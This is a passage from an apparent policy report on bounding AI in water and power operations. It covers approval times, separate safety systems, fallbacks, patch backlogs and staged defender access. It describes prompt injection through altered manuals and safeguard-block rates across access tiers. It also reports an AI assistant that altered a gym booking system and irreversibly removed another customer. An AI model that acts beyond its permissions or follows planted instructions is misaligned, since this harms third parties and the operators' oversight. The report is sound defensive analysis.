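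Approval is more useful if the approver has a separate source of information. The grid company could require the second engineer to check live line measurements and write down a preferred action before seeing the assistant's. This takes longer, so it is practical for only a few actions. An engineer who gets 120 approval requests in a 12-hour shift has at most six minutes for each, even with no other work. Routine, reversible actions should run without approval within fixed limits or stay manual, so that the engineer has time to check the five requests that could black out a town.

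CISA also recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses. An experienced operator may hear that a pump is running badly while the dashboard still shows green.

### Five criteria for judging a deployment

Thapa and colleagues derive five assurance criteria from the conditions infrastructure operators work under. For each criterion, they contrast what research usually measures with what an operator needs to know.

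| Criterion | What research usually measures | What an operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment time | The accuracy or speed of a detector | The whole time from the start of unsafe behaviour until it has been stopped or made harmless |
| Explainability and interpretability | Which inputs influenced a model's output | Enough information to decide whether to trust, escalate, override or fall back |
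| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to one type of attack in a controlled test | Acceptable safety when several attacks and operating problems coincide |
| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Signed files, scans and secure sources | A list of components, control over updates and quick rollback |
| Incident response | Separate tools for logging, monitoring and quarantine | A way to isolate the AI, keep the evidence and continue the service |

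The criteria help identify where a good test result is little evidence of how an AI system will perform at a plant. For example, a detector that is right 99% of the time fails the first criterion if nobody can act on its alerts soon enough. The criteria have no pass marks, and Thapa and colleagues don't claim that they form a complete compliance scheme. They also aren't based on evidence that operators who meet them have fewer accidents.

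The second criterion is the hardest to meet with current tools. An engineer deciding on a switching action needs to see which document the advice came from, how old that document is, which limit the action would approach and what the alternatives are. CISA and its partners call it an open question whether existing explanation tools are adequate for OT. A fluent explanation written by the model may increase the engineer's trust in a wrong answer.

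For the third, the waterworks could ask its supplier what happens if an attacker alters the pump manual, uses a stolen account and waits for a storm. A supplier that has tested its assistant only against hidden instructions can't answer that.

### Counting the minutes

Suppose the waterworks lets an AI system choose which pumps run, and the system closes the outlet valve of a pump that is still turning. The trapped water heats up, and after 12 minutes the pump's seals fail. The table adds up the minutes staff need to intervene.

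| Step | Minutes by day | Minutes at night |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: a temperature alarm sounds | 2 | 2 |
| Validation: the operator checks that the sensor is right | 4 | 4 |
| Escalation: the operator reaches the duty engineer | 3 | 15 |
| Approval: the engineer agrees to stop the pump | 5 | 5 |
| Containment: the pump stops and the operator confirms it | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 28 |

During the day, the pump fails four minutes before staff can stop it, and at night the gap is 16 minutes. A faster detector can't close either gap, because detection takes only two minutes. If the control-room operator is allowed to stop the pump without escalation or approval, the total response time drops to eight minutes. That should be fast enough, but an operator who first spends five minutes on another alarm will be too late.

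Stopping the pump must therefore be automatic. A simple temperature switch needs only the detection and containment steps, which take four minutes in total, and it works the same way at night. The pump can stay off until a person restarts it, because nothing breaks while it is stopped.

The same calculation gives a different result for the chlorine dose. Suppose that treated water spends five hours in a storage tank before it reaches homes, and that staff take a sample every two hours and get the result an hour later. A wrong dose can then go unnoticed for up to three hours. The other steps take 26 minutes at night, so staff can close the tank's outlet within 3 hours and 26 minutes. That leaves more than an hour and a half to spare, so a person can make this decision. If staff sampled only once a day, wrongly dosed water could reach homes before anyone noticed, however fast the approval.

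Real approvals may take much longer than five minutes. Discussing attacks in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says that "the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour." An hour's delay would bring the daytime total to 71 minutes. In November 2026, CISA urged organisations to name in advance the people authorised to contain an attack, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Naming them in advance also shortens escalation and approval when an AI system fails without an attacker.

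An automatic stop can also do harm. Every false alarm interrupts the service, and an attacker who learns what triggers the stop can cause it on purpose. Stopping one pump is acceptable because the tank still holds water, but automatically disconnecting a transmission line could overload neighbouring lines. The grid company therefore has to examine what state each action would leave the grid in before automating it.

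### Keeping the safety system separate

The automatic stop shouldn't depend on the AI that caused the problem. Process plants use safety instrumented systems for this. Each has a sensor, a simple logic unit and a switch or valve that brings the process to a safe state. IEC 61511, the industry's standard for these systems, calls for them to be separate enough from the ordinary control system that a failure in it can't disable the protection.

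An engineer can test the separation by imagining that an attacker controls the AI, the server it runs on and every account it uses. If the attacker could raise the temperature at which the pump stops, or feed the switch a false reading, the protection isn't separate. A maintenance laptop that connects to both systems would also break the separation. The AI may still receive a copy of the safety system's readings over a one-way link.

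A second AI might recognise dangers that a fixed switch misses and can usefully give an earlier warning, but the switch should work without it. Thapa and colleagues warn that AI-driven protective systems can amplify a disturbance, for instance when several of them respond to each other. CISA adds that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires.

Separation requires spending on duplicate sensors and regular tests. The cost is modest at a small plant because a few hazards account for most of the possible harm.

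### What takes over

An AI system can fail by stopping, which staff notice quickly, or by continuing to run while producing wrong outputs. CISA advises operators to set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. These thresholds matter most in the second case.

If an AI sets the chlorine dose, the waterworks could define three modes of control. In normal operation, the controller uses the AI's setting. If no new setting arrives for 15 minutes, or the measured chlorine moves outside its expected range, the controller goes back to the fixed formula. If the formula or its sensor also fails, staff set the pump by hand. Without the 15-minute rule, the controller might keep using the AI's last setting for hours while the quality of the river water changed.

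The last mode depends on people who still know how to do the work. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to replace human labour gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. If the waterworks used the assistant to reduce its control-room staff from two to one, and manual operation takes two, its documents would describe a fallback that it no longer had the staff to run.

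The plant may need its fallback for a long time. In 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, a planning framework that assumes operators can't trust their internet connection or suppliers, and that attackers are already in the OT network. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that operators should be able to run in isolation for weeks or months. An assistant hosted in a supplier's cloud would be unavailable during that time. Lee adds that an AI supplier could disappear overnight after a fall in the market, and advises operators to ask for continuity commitments before they buy.

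Duncan Greatwood, whose company Xage Security sells access controls, points out that isolation doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside. The waterworks therefore still needs controls between its own zones after it disconnects from everyone else.

### Unapproved tools

The limits so far work only if the operator knows which AI its staff use, so they don't cover shadow AI. If a technician photographs an alarm screen and asks a public chatbot about it on a phone, plant details leave the site, the advice comes back without a log or a source check, and the exchange bypasses the plant's firewalls.

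A ban is hard to enforce on personal phones and may lead staff to hide their AI use. Thapa and colleagues recommend giving staff an approved alternative that keeps logs and controls access. The waterworks could offer an assistant that answers questions about the plant's manuals and has no connection to the controllers. The tool has to be quick to access from the control room, or the technician will use the phone again. On company machines, the operator can also record traffic to AI services and inspect prompts for sensitive data, as CISA suggests.

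Contractors need the same rules, because a maintenance firm that loads the plant's drawings into its own AI assistant creates the same exposure. The waterworks may never find out unless the contract requires the firm to disclose this.

### Supplier updates, inventories and rollback

Equipment can also acquire AI without anyone at the plant choosing it. Some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. CISA advises operators to write several rights into their contracts:

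- The supplier says which AI features a product contains and where the models run.
- The operator can switch those features on and off.
- The product can run on site, or at least without a constant connection to the supplier.
- The supplier tells its customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- The supplier doesn't train models on the plant's data without permission.

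A small utility has little bargaining power, and a large supplier may refuse its requests. The NCSC tells operators to ask whether they can influence a supplier's security design. If they can't, their remaining choices are to leave the AI feature off, put the device in its own network zone or buy a different product.

To control updates, the operator first needs an inventory. A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, much like ingredients on a food label, and an AI bill of materials would add models and data. Thapa and colleagues consider the tools for producing the AI version immature. The waterworks can start with a page for each AI system that records:

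- the model, its version and where it runs;
- the documents and data it reads, and who can change them;
- its tools, permissions and login;
- the people and systems that use its output;
- the last version that worked properly, and who can switch the system off.

It is easy to forget the list of people and systems that use an AI assistant's output. If the maintenance software starts to read the assistant's pump forecasts, an assistant that previously only gave advice now influences decisions in that software.

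OT staff often have to wait months to install an update, while a cloud supplier may replace a model overnight. The waterworks should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. It can then run the new version alongside the old one on the same readings and investigate the differences, without showing the new version's advice to the control room. But keeping a fixed version means the plant also waits longer for security improvements, and the supplier will eventually retire the old model.

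Rollback means returning to an earlier state that worked. For an AI assistant, that state includes the model's instructions, document library and settings as well as the model itself. If an altered manual caused the trouble, restoring last month's model won't help. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the operator can only roll back to the fixed formula. Thapa and colleagues note that proof that a file is genuine shows where a component came from, but not whether it behaves safely in the plant.

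### Signs of a badly bounded deployment

A deployment with poor limits can run for months without an accident. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* lists common weak points, including overly broad permissions, shared credentials, missing audit trails and outputs that pass unchecked into other systems. In a plant, staff might notice them in these forms:

- The log shows a setting changed under an engineer's name while that engineer was on holiday, because the AI uses the engineer's account.
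- The AI's list of permissions has only grown since installation. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a company reviews an agent's access once, at the start, and an attacker later inherits all of it through a minor tool.
- Staff approve every recommendation within seconds and haven't rejected one for months.
- The control room learns of a new model version from a change in its answers.
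- Nobody on the night shift knows how to turn the AI off, or has run the line without it.
- After a fault, staff can't establish whether the AI, a person or a broken sensor caused it. Lee writes that too many operators already lack the data for such an investigation.

The first visible incident may be small. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that had been asked to reserve gym classes. It altered the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed, removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. The assistant did what its user wanted, but it could change other people's bookings without approval. An agent with the same access to the waterworks' maintenance calendar might move the yearly shutdown to make room for another job, and staff might not notice until the contractor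 had taken other work.

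## Hardening the industry around the model

The waterworks can limit its own AI, but other organisations wrote most of the software that enforces those limits. Its remote-access gateway contains code from volunteers and small companies that do not know the plant uses it. A flaw in that code could let an attacker past several layers of protection at once. The waterworks has no staff who could find or repair the flaw, so it depends on a chain of organisations that have no authority over one another.

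### One flaw, from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library, meaning that anyone can read and reuse its code, and billions of devices contain it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the library and wrote a working exploit. The exploit forged certificates, the digital documents with which one computer proves its identity to another. An attacker could have used it to run a fake banking site that looked genuine. The library now has a repair.

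Suppose the waterworks' gateway contains wolfSSL. An attacker who has a forged certificate and can intercept the gateway's traffic might pose as the manufacturer's update server. The table shows how long the repair might take to reach the plant. The 14-day figure is the average time Anthropic reported for repairing serious flaws found by Mythos Preview, and the other times are invented.

| Step | Who does it | Days | Running total |
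|---|---|---|---|
| Validation: reproduce the flaw, judge its severity, check for an existing repair | The finder or an outside security firm | 20 | 20 |
| Private report and repair | The library's maintainers | 14 | 34 |
| New gateway software, built and tested | The gateway's manufacturer | 60 | 94 |
| Test with the plant's own settings | The waterworks | 10 | 104 |
| Wait for the yearly shutdown and install | The waterworks | 150 | 254 |

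The first report is private because a public one would help attackers. By convention, finders publish the details after 90 days or, if a repair comes out within that time, about 45 days after the repair. Here the details would appear on about day 79, before the manufacturer has finished its new software and 175 days before the waterworks installs it. Attackers may not need the details, since they can compare the old and new versions of open-source code and see what changed.

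A better model can speed up discovery, validation and repair, but validation and repair take only 34 of the 254 days. If the waterworks kept a spare gateway, it could swap the devices without waiting for the shutdown and finish on day 104.

### When reports arrive faster than repairs

Suppose the maintainers of water plant software can fix 40 flaws a month. Researchers used to report 30 a month, so none waited long. AI tools have now raised that number to 100.

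| Months since the increase | Flaws waiting, at 40 repairs a month | Wait for a new report | Flaws waiting, at 80 repairs a month | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 3 months | 40 | 2 weeks |
| 6 | 360 | 9 months | 120 | 6 weeks |
| 12 | 720 | 18 months | 240 | 3 months |

At 40 repairs a month, the wait for a new report to be repaired reaches about 90 days after two months. If maintainers repair flaws in the order they are reported and finders keep to their disclosure deadline, flaws reported later become public before anyone repairs them. Doubling the repair rate delays that point by ten months.

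Attackers cannot exploit a flaw that nobody knows about. Once defenders find it and it joins the queue for fixes, attackers may learn of it because the list leaks or the disclosure deadline passes. They could also find it themselves with a similar model, whether or not defenders had looked for it. If defenders stopped searching, they would therefore remove only the risk from leaks and deadlines, and would leave the flaws in place for attackers to find.

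Maintainers can reduce the danger by repairing the worst flaws first, if they can identify them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Because Claude rated about nine in ten flaws this severely, its ratings are little help in deciding which to repair first.

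### Whose count of repairs

Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and repaired 629 flaws, or 12%. In May the dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 repairs, according to a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026). Repairs rose more than sixfold in under six months, but reported flaws without a known repair also rose, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

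A separate count covers the organisations that Anthropic gave early access to Mythos models. They found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports over 135,000 flaws in total, including those Anthropic found itself, and over 9,300 released patches. Only 33 organisations supplied data, so the true numbers are probably higher.

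Outsiders find these figures hard to check. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. Anthropic's May report had explained that publishing details before users have updated would put those users at risk. The day that report came out, the company opened a ledger that lists a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Once the details are published, anyone can confirm that they match the hash, though a match doesn't show that the flaw was serious.

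Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, found in September that the ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed while the dashboard listed 421. He also questioned the high share of findings that reviewers judged real. The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined five findings from Mythos and confirmed one vulnerability. One project is weak evidence, but the security firms' figure does include flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix.

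Anthropic warns that a released patch may not have reached many users. A utility's safety depends on its plants running the repaired software, but none of these counts shows how many plants do. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that more than 150 organisations supported in August 2026, proposes more useful measures: how many organisations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks, and whether repairs work.

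### Helping the people who write repairs

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with a large number of poor AI-generated reports from other people. Of the 5,087 reports maintainers had received by November, 3,225 came without an independent check. Some maintainers ask for unchecked reports, but maintainers then have to work out for themselves whether each reported flaw is real.

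Anthropic supports Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that helps maintainers sort and process security reports. In October it added OSS Scanner, which offers free, regular scans and suggested repairs to projects that sign up. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) notes that nobody reviews the scanner's reports before they go out, so some could be wrong. The service could add to maintainers' backlog unless the suggested repairs save more time than the false reports take up.

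Companies that own their code can patch it faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, largely because they were repairing their own software and didn't need anyone else's agreement. *The Defender's Window*, by OpenAI president Brockman, describes a similar aim at OpenAI, for an AI agent to write the patch, add a test that would catch the flaw if it returned, and confirm that the original attack no longer works. People would still review important changes. With all this, a maintainer could start by reviewing a tested repair instead of investigating an unexplained crash.

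RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) proposes a way to share these programmes' findings with infrastructure operators. Experts from several sectors would meet in cycles of four to six weeks to review the findings and write concrete guidance. A small utility could use the guidance without assessing the models itself.

### Giving defenders a head start

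Staged access means giving vetted defenders a powerful model earlier, or with fewer blocks, than other users. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this, but they started from different ends of the market.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What they get | Repairs counted | Route to a small utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic, April to October 2026) | About 200 chosen organisations, mostly with software that many others rely on | Mythos models, plus up to $100 million in usage credits for the programme | Over 9,300 patches, from partners' and Anthropic's data | Its suppliers |
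| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic, three tiers since October) | Verified security teams, infrastructure operators, testing firms and maintainers, depending on the tier | Fewer blocks on security work | No separate total | Direct application to the lowest tier |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Verified defenders, in tiers based on trust, need and how many others they protect | More capable and permissive models | No total in OpenAI's plan | Security companies, sector bodies and programmes that CISA supports |
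| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (OpenAI, since September) | Essential services, local governments and others with few resources | Part of a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support | No total in OpenAI's announcement | Direct application or a public-sector pilot |

#### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the second round in June, which added about 150 organisations, including some in power and water. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The manufacturer of a small waterworks' controllers might meet that standard, even though the waterworks itself would not.

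Even large US power companies, including Duke Energy, spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos before getting it in late summer, according to Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers incident investigation, malware analysis and checking for flaws. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Specialized Access removes most of the remaining blocks for a few organisations that test high-risk systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews applicants for this tier with the US government.

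Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attacks, running each one five times under each access tier's safeguards. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the safeguards interrupted 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34.

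The waterworks' contractor, who wanted a working test for the chlorine controller, would probably need Red Team Access. Approval may take a few weeks, and even then the safeguards can block tests of high-risk safety systems. The chlorine line might count as one, so the contractor should ask Anthropic before promising the waterworks a test. A city that owns a waterworks may have another option. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that verified public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's cloud for the US government. A city without such a team would still need someone to do the work.

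The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Anthropic launched in October, therefore works through companies that already serve utilities, including Dragos, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Anthropic gives them models, engineers on site and research on threats. Rockwell makes industrial controllers, and a repair it makes to one of its products could reach every plant that uses that product. Sabin found it unclear how the partners would test repairs without disrupting a utility, and who would pay for the computing. When Anthropic (2026) announced the programme, it conceded that its earlier efforts had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

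#### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) puts water, wastewater and electricity operators among its priorities. OpenAI had already approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, its set of cyber models and tools for verified defenders. Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with OpenAI's main models, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models for more sensitive tasks.

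The new programme also includes a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which supports thousands of US public bodies, including utilities. The pilot gives an initial group of water and public-sector defenders guided training and hands-on help. For a waterworks with two people in the control room, this could matter more than access to a model, because someone has to judge the model's findings and arrange the repairs.

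OpenAI says earlier help to US states and utilities after attacks on water systems let teams check code, write patches and confirm repairs while the water kept running. This suggests small utilities can benefit, though this is OpenAI's own account and the company doesn't say how many did.

The $1 billion should also be treated with some caution. Much of it is access to OpenAI's own products, whose prices the company sets, and OpenAI wants it used within six months. A waterworks that found a flaw in October and had its next shutdown in June would install the repair after the subsidy had run out, so it should ask at the start who will help it then.

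### Narrow or broad access

In April 2026, the month Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its first partners, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argued against confining such models to a few approved organisations. Criminals already get useful help from weaker models and will adopt whatever becomes available. Strong capabilities also spread quickly, so the defenders' lead is temporary and does little good if few of them can use it. OpenAI wanted many defenders to have access, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive models.

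Anthropic argued in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. If someone released such a model without strong safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software much more cheaply. The defenders whose code most people depend on should therefore get access first. But Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools.

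The two companies agree that the lead is short and that users need vetting. They disagree about whether it is worse, in the meantime, for a capable model to fall into the wrong hands or for a defender to go without one. The answer depends partly on how often attackers get into vetted accounts. If each approved organisation has a 0.5% chance of a break-in each year, 50 organisations would have a 22% chance of at least one a year, and 2,000 would have about ten a year on average. A developer can close a stolen account, though, if it notices the break-in in time.

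Waiting is also risky, because attackers may get a comparable model in the meantime. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. If that gap had held for Mythos Preview, attackers could have had a comparable model between August and November, and the power companies that got access in late summer would have lost most of their head start. AISI didn't predict that open models would match April's jump, so the head start may have lasted longer. Schneier disputes that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the restriction gave defenders less time than Anthropic claimed.

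Narrow access makes most sense for the makers of widely used software, because a few accounts can produce repairs for millions of users. It doesn't help a waterworks find a forgotten remote connection or a badly configured firewall, which only someone with access to the plant can check. An ordinary model may be good enough for much of that work. Brockman asked a publicly available OpenAI model to examine his personal website, and it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. Brockman's company sells the model, and a website is much easier to repair than a water plant, but configuration errors are common in both.

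Anthropic has since moved towards broader access. It expects many companies that do defensive work to qualify for its lowest tier, usually within days.

### Sharing information about attackers

A developer that closes an attacker's account protects only its own service. In the earlier example, an attacker blocked after 20 attempts had a 2% chance of success. If the attacker can make 20 attempts with each of five developers, the chance is almost 10%. The chance falls back to about 2% if the first developer warns the other four in time and they recognise the attacker.

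Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee that the Forum's six members have a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying model capabilities (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). OpenAI wants the Forum or a similar body to pass on signs of abuse faster, because attackers spread their work over several models, accounts and platforms. Sharing information does not stop someone from misusing a downloaded model on their own machine.

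Competitors also have to be careful about what they tell each other. Meserole asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Companies that volunteer information to the government also need to know when it might become public. Developers that fear lawsuits or bad publicity may share information too late.

Utilities share threat information through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), each of which collects it from members in one sector and sends out warnings. Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* describes a newer group that connects large companies from several sectors and exchanges information with the ISACs. Meserole recommends building on these existing bodies, because organisations already trust them and a new institution would take longer to set up.

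He also advises them to focus on information recipients can use. The control room can't act on a warning that only says attackers are using AI against water systems, but it might need just ten minutes to act on one that names the gateway model and software version and gives a setting that blocks the attack. The open letter asks suppliers to issue interim guidance of this kind, which would help the waterworks during the months before it can install a repair. The letter sets no deadlines, and its supporters can't compel anyone to follow it.

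### When a plant can't install the repair

As software makers fix flaws faster, they will send more updates to plants that can install very few. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in the electricity industry magazine POWER, expects suppliers to concentrate on current products and drop older ones, leaving operators with a lot of unsupported software. Web servers already have this problem. After flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, became public in October, most exposed servers were running versions too old for an official patch, according to the Hindustan Times opinion article *How AI Can Prevent More System Outages*.

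Updates can also cause outages, so the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure recommends careful testing and staged rollouts. Suppose that installing an update before the shutdown has a 2% chance of stopping the chlorine line, and that there is a 0.1% chance of an attack through the flaw before then. The waterworks should wait if the attack would do ten times as much harm as the stoppage, but install the update now if it would do 50 times as much. The 0.1% is a guess, but the calculation shows that severe harm can justify updating before the shutdown even when an attack is unlikely.

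No update exists for the old chlorine controller, so the waterworks needs compensating controls, which make a flaw harder to reach or limit its effects without removing it. Simonovich names firewalls, separate network segments, lists of permitted software and regular backups of known-safe settings. The open letter adds that operators should verify the controls they apply.

| Weakness in the controller | Compensating control | How to check it | What remains |
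|---|---|---|---|
| It accepts commands from any machine | A firewall that allows commands from one engineering workstation | Send a harmless command from another machine | An attacker who controls the workstation |
| Its settings page has a known flaw | A block on the page from every network zone | Try to open the page from each zone | Someone who connects directly to the controller |
| It can't detect changes to its program | A monthly comparison with a stored copy | Alter a test copy and see whether the comparison finds it | Up to a month of undetected changes |
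| Malware could erase its program | An offline copy and a spare controller | Restore the copy on the spare | The interruption while staff swap the devices |

A firewall may contain the same flawed library as the gateway behind it, so that one exploit defeats both. The waterworks can check its software inventories for such overlaps before relying on two devices as separate layers of defense.

Some flaws will go unfixed for years, so plants must also be able to keep working after an attack. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to the US government and Congress. The industry group wants operational resilience to become a central aim of AI security policy, alongside better basic security and AI defences suited to plants.

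### When many operators depend on one supplier

Suppose that 100 waterworks each use an AI assistant that is out of service on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, an average of one plant loses its assistant each day, and more than five lose theirs on fewer than one day in a thousand, so neighbouring plants can lend staff. If all 100 assistants use the same model in the same cloud, each is still out of service on 1% of days, but all the plants lose their assistants on the same three or four days a year, when no neighbour has staff to spare.

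Regulators and operators know little about where infrastructure uses AI or how dependent on it infrastructure has become, and no method of monitoring this is widely used. RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes a project with AISI to develop indicators of how exposed a sector is, where its weaknesses come from and how well developed its safeguards are. A water regulator could use these indicators to learn that 60 utilities rely on the same model before an outage reveals it.

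Buying AI assistants from different companies may not prevent shared weaknesses, because the assistants can run on the same model or cloud. Similarly, if most software makers search their code for flaws with the same two or three models, a type of flaw that those models fail to detect may remain in all their products. Some of the search should use other methods, such as human review or tools that feed random input to a program until it crashes.

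Concentration also has advantages. A large cloud company can afford security staff that no small utility could hire, and one repair to its service protects every customer. It would make little sense for the waterworks to run its own model just to avoid sharing a supplier. It can instead make sure it is able to treat water without the assistant, so that an outage at the supplier is only an inconvenience.

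Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI helps to manage the power grid, but the data centres that run AI need electricity, water and telecommunications. In a blackout, the grid company could lose its AI assistant just when staff wanted help restoring power. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems that utilities still struggle with.

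Their resilience agenda, addressed to US federal and state governments and businesses, draws on established practices for bringing new technology into critical systems. They want its remedies in place now, while heavy investment in AI can cover the cost and before changes become too expensive. Antitrust worries, tight budgets and the rush to adopt AI could slow this down, but their argument about timing is sound, because a utility can ask for a second supplier or a way to run without the cloud much more easily before it signs a contract than after it has dismissed the staff who knew the old system.

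Kolasky, one of the three, also wrote the article *From Code to Concrete*, which calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that make AI possible, so that the failure of one component doesn't spread. The grid company could start by asking its AI supplier which data centres run the assistant and which power lines feed them. If its own lines are among them, the company's plan for restoring power after a blackout can't rely on the assistant.

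## Assigning responsibility among developers, operators and regulators

The grid company's AI supplier may refuse to say which data centres run the assistant. Whether the company can insist on an answer depends on its contract and the law. The same is true of most layers that another organisation maintains. If everyone assumes somebody else maintains a layer, it can be missing for years before a failure reveals the gap.

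### Four questions for each layer

An operator that has mapped its routes to harm already has a list of layers. For each one, it can ask four questions:

1. Who can see the hazard? This is whoever would notice first that the layer has weakened or that an attack has reached it.
2. Who can act? This party can repair the layer or use it without asking for permission.
3. Who can pay? The cost includes staff time, testing and lost output as well as equipment.
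4. Who answers for a failure? This party has to explain what happened and may owe compensation or a fine.

Where possible, the answers should name a post, such as the duty engineer, rather than "the vendor", so that staff know whom to call at night. The fourth answer should also cite the law or contract clause that creates the duty. If nobody can find one, the operator should write "nobody", even when everyone agrees who ought to be responsible.

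When one party is the answer to all four questions, the layer needs little further discussion. When the answers differ, a party that sees a hazard it can't stop must be required to warn the party that can, and a party that can act but can't afford to needs outside funding.

### The grid company's assistant

In this table, the vendor sells the assistant and the developer trained the model inside it. The last column assumes an ordinary software contract.

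| Layer | Who can see the hazard | Who can act | Who can pay | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of the original document | Its publisher | The publisher | The publisher | Nobody, if the document was free |
| Check of the document's origin | The vendor and the company | The vendor builds it, the company runs it | The company, through its fees | Unclear |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | The developer | The developer | The developer | The vendor, up to the limit in the contract |
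| Second engineer's approval | The shift manager | The company | The company | The company |
| Separate load calculation and interlock | The company's engineers | The company | The company | The company |
| Switching off the assistant | Often the vendor first | The vendor or the control room | The company | Unclear |

Neither the vendor nor the grid company has a clear duty to switch off the assistant. Suppose that three of the vendor's other customers report strange switching advice one evening. The vendor suspects an altered document and spends the night checking. The grid company could disconnect its assistant in a minute, but it doesn't know about the problem, and its contract doesn't oblige the vendor to report a suspicion. A clause could require the vendor to phone the control room within an hour of suspecting a problem. The vendor may fear being sued over a false alarm, so the clause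 should protect warnings given in good faith. The grid company should also authorise the control room in writing to disconnect the assistant without consulting anyone.

Responsibility for the origin check is similarly unclear. If an engineer loads a file without a valid signature, the vendor can blame the engineer for loading it, and the company can blame the vendor's software for accepting it. The vendor and the company could agree that the software rejects such files by default and that a named engineer is responsible for each exception.

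### The attack on the waterworks

| Layer | Who can see the hazard | Who can act | Who can pay | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and account closure | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, where a law covers it; nobody for a downloaded model |
| Warning about a planned attack | The developer or the police | The waterworks, once it knows | The developer and public agencies | Nobody |
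| Repair of the gateway's software | The maintainers and the manufacturer | The manufacturer writes it, the waterworks installs it | The manufacturer and its customers | Unclear for old products |
| Separate office and plant networks | The IT contractor | The contractor and the waterworks | The waterworks, with difficulty | The waterworks |
| Physical limit on the chlorine pump | The plant engineer | The waterworks | The waterworks | The waterworks |
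| Warning to the public | The waterworks and the health authority | Both | Both | Both, under local law |

The duty to warn of a planned attack is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a developer closes an account because the user uploaded firmware for a chlorine controller and asked how to override it. The developer doesn't know which plants use that controller and may not want to disclose a customer's conversation. The user continues with a downloaded model that nobody monitors, and the waterworks never hears about it. The developer could instead send the controller's model number, without the user's name, to the water sector's information-sharing centre. The centre could then warn its members, though this only helps if someone at the waterworks reads the warning.

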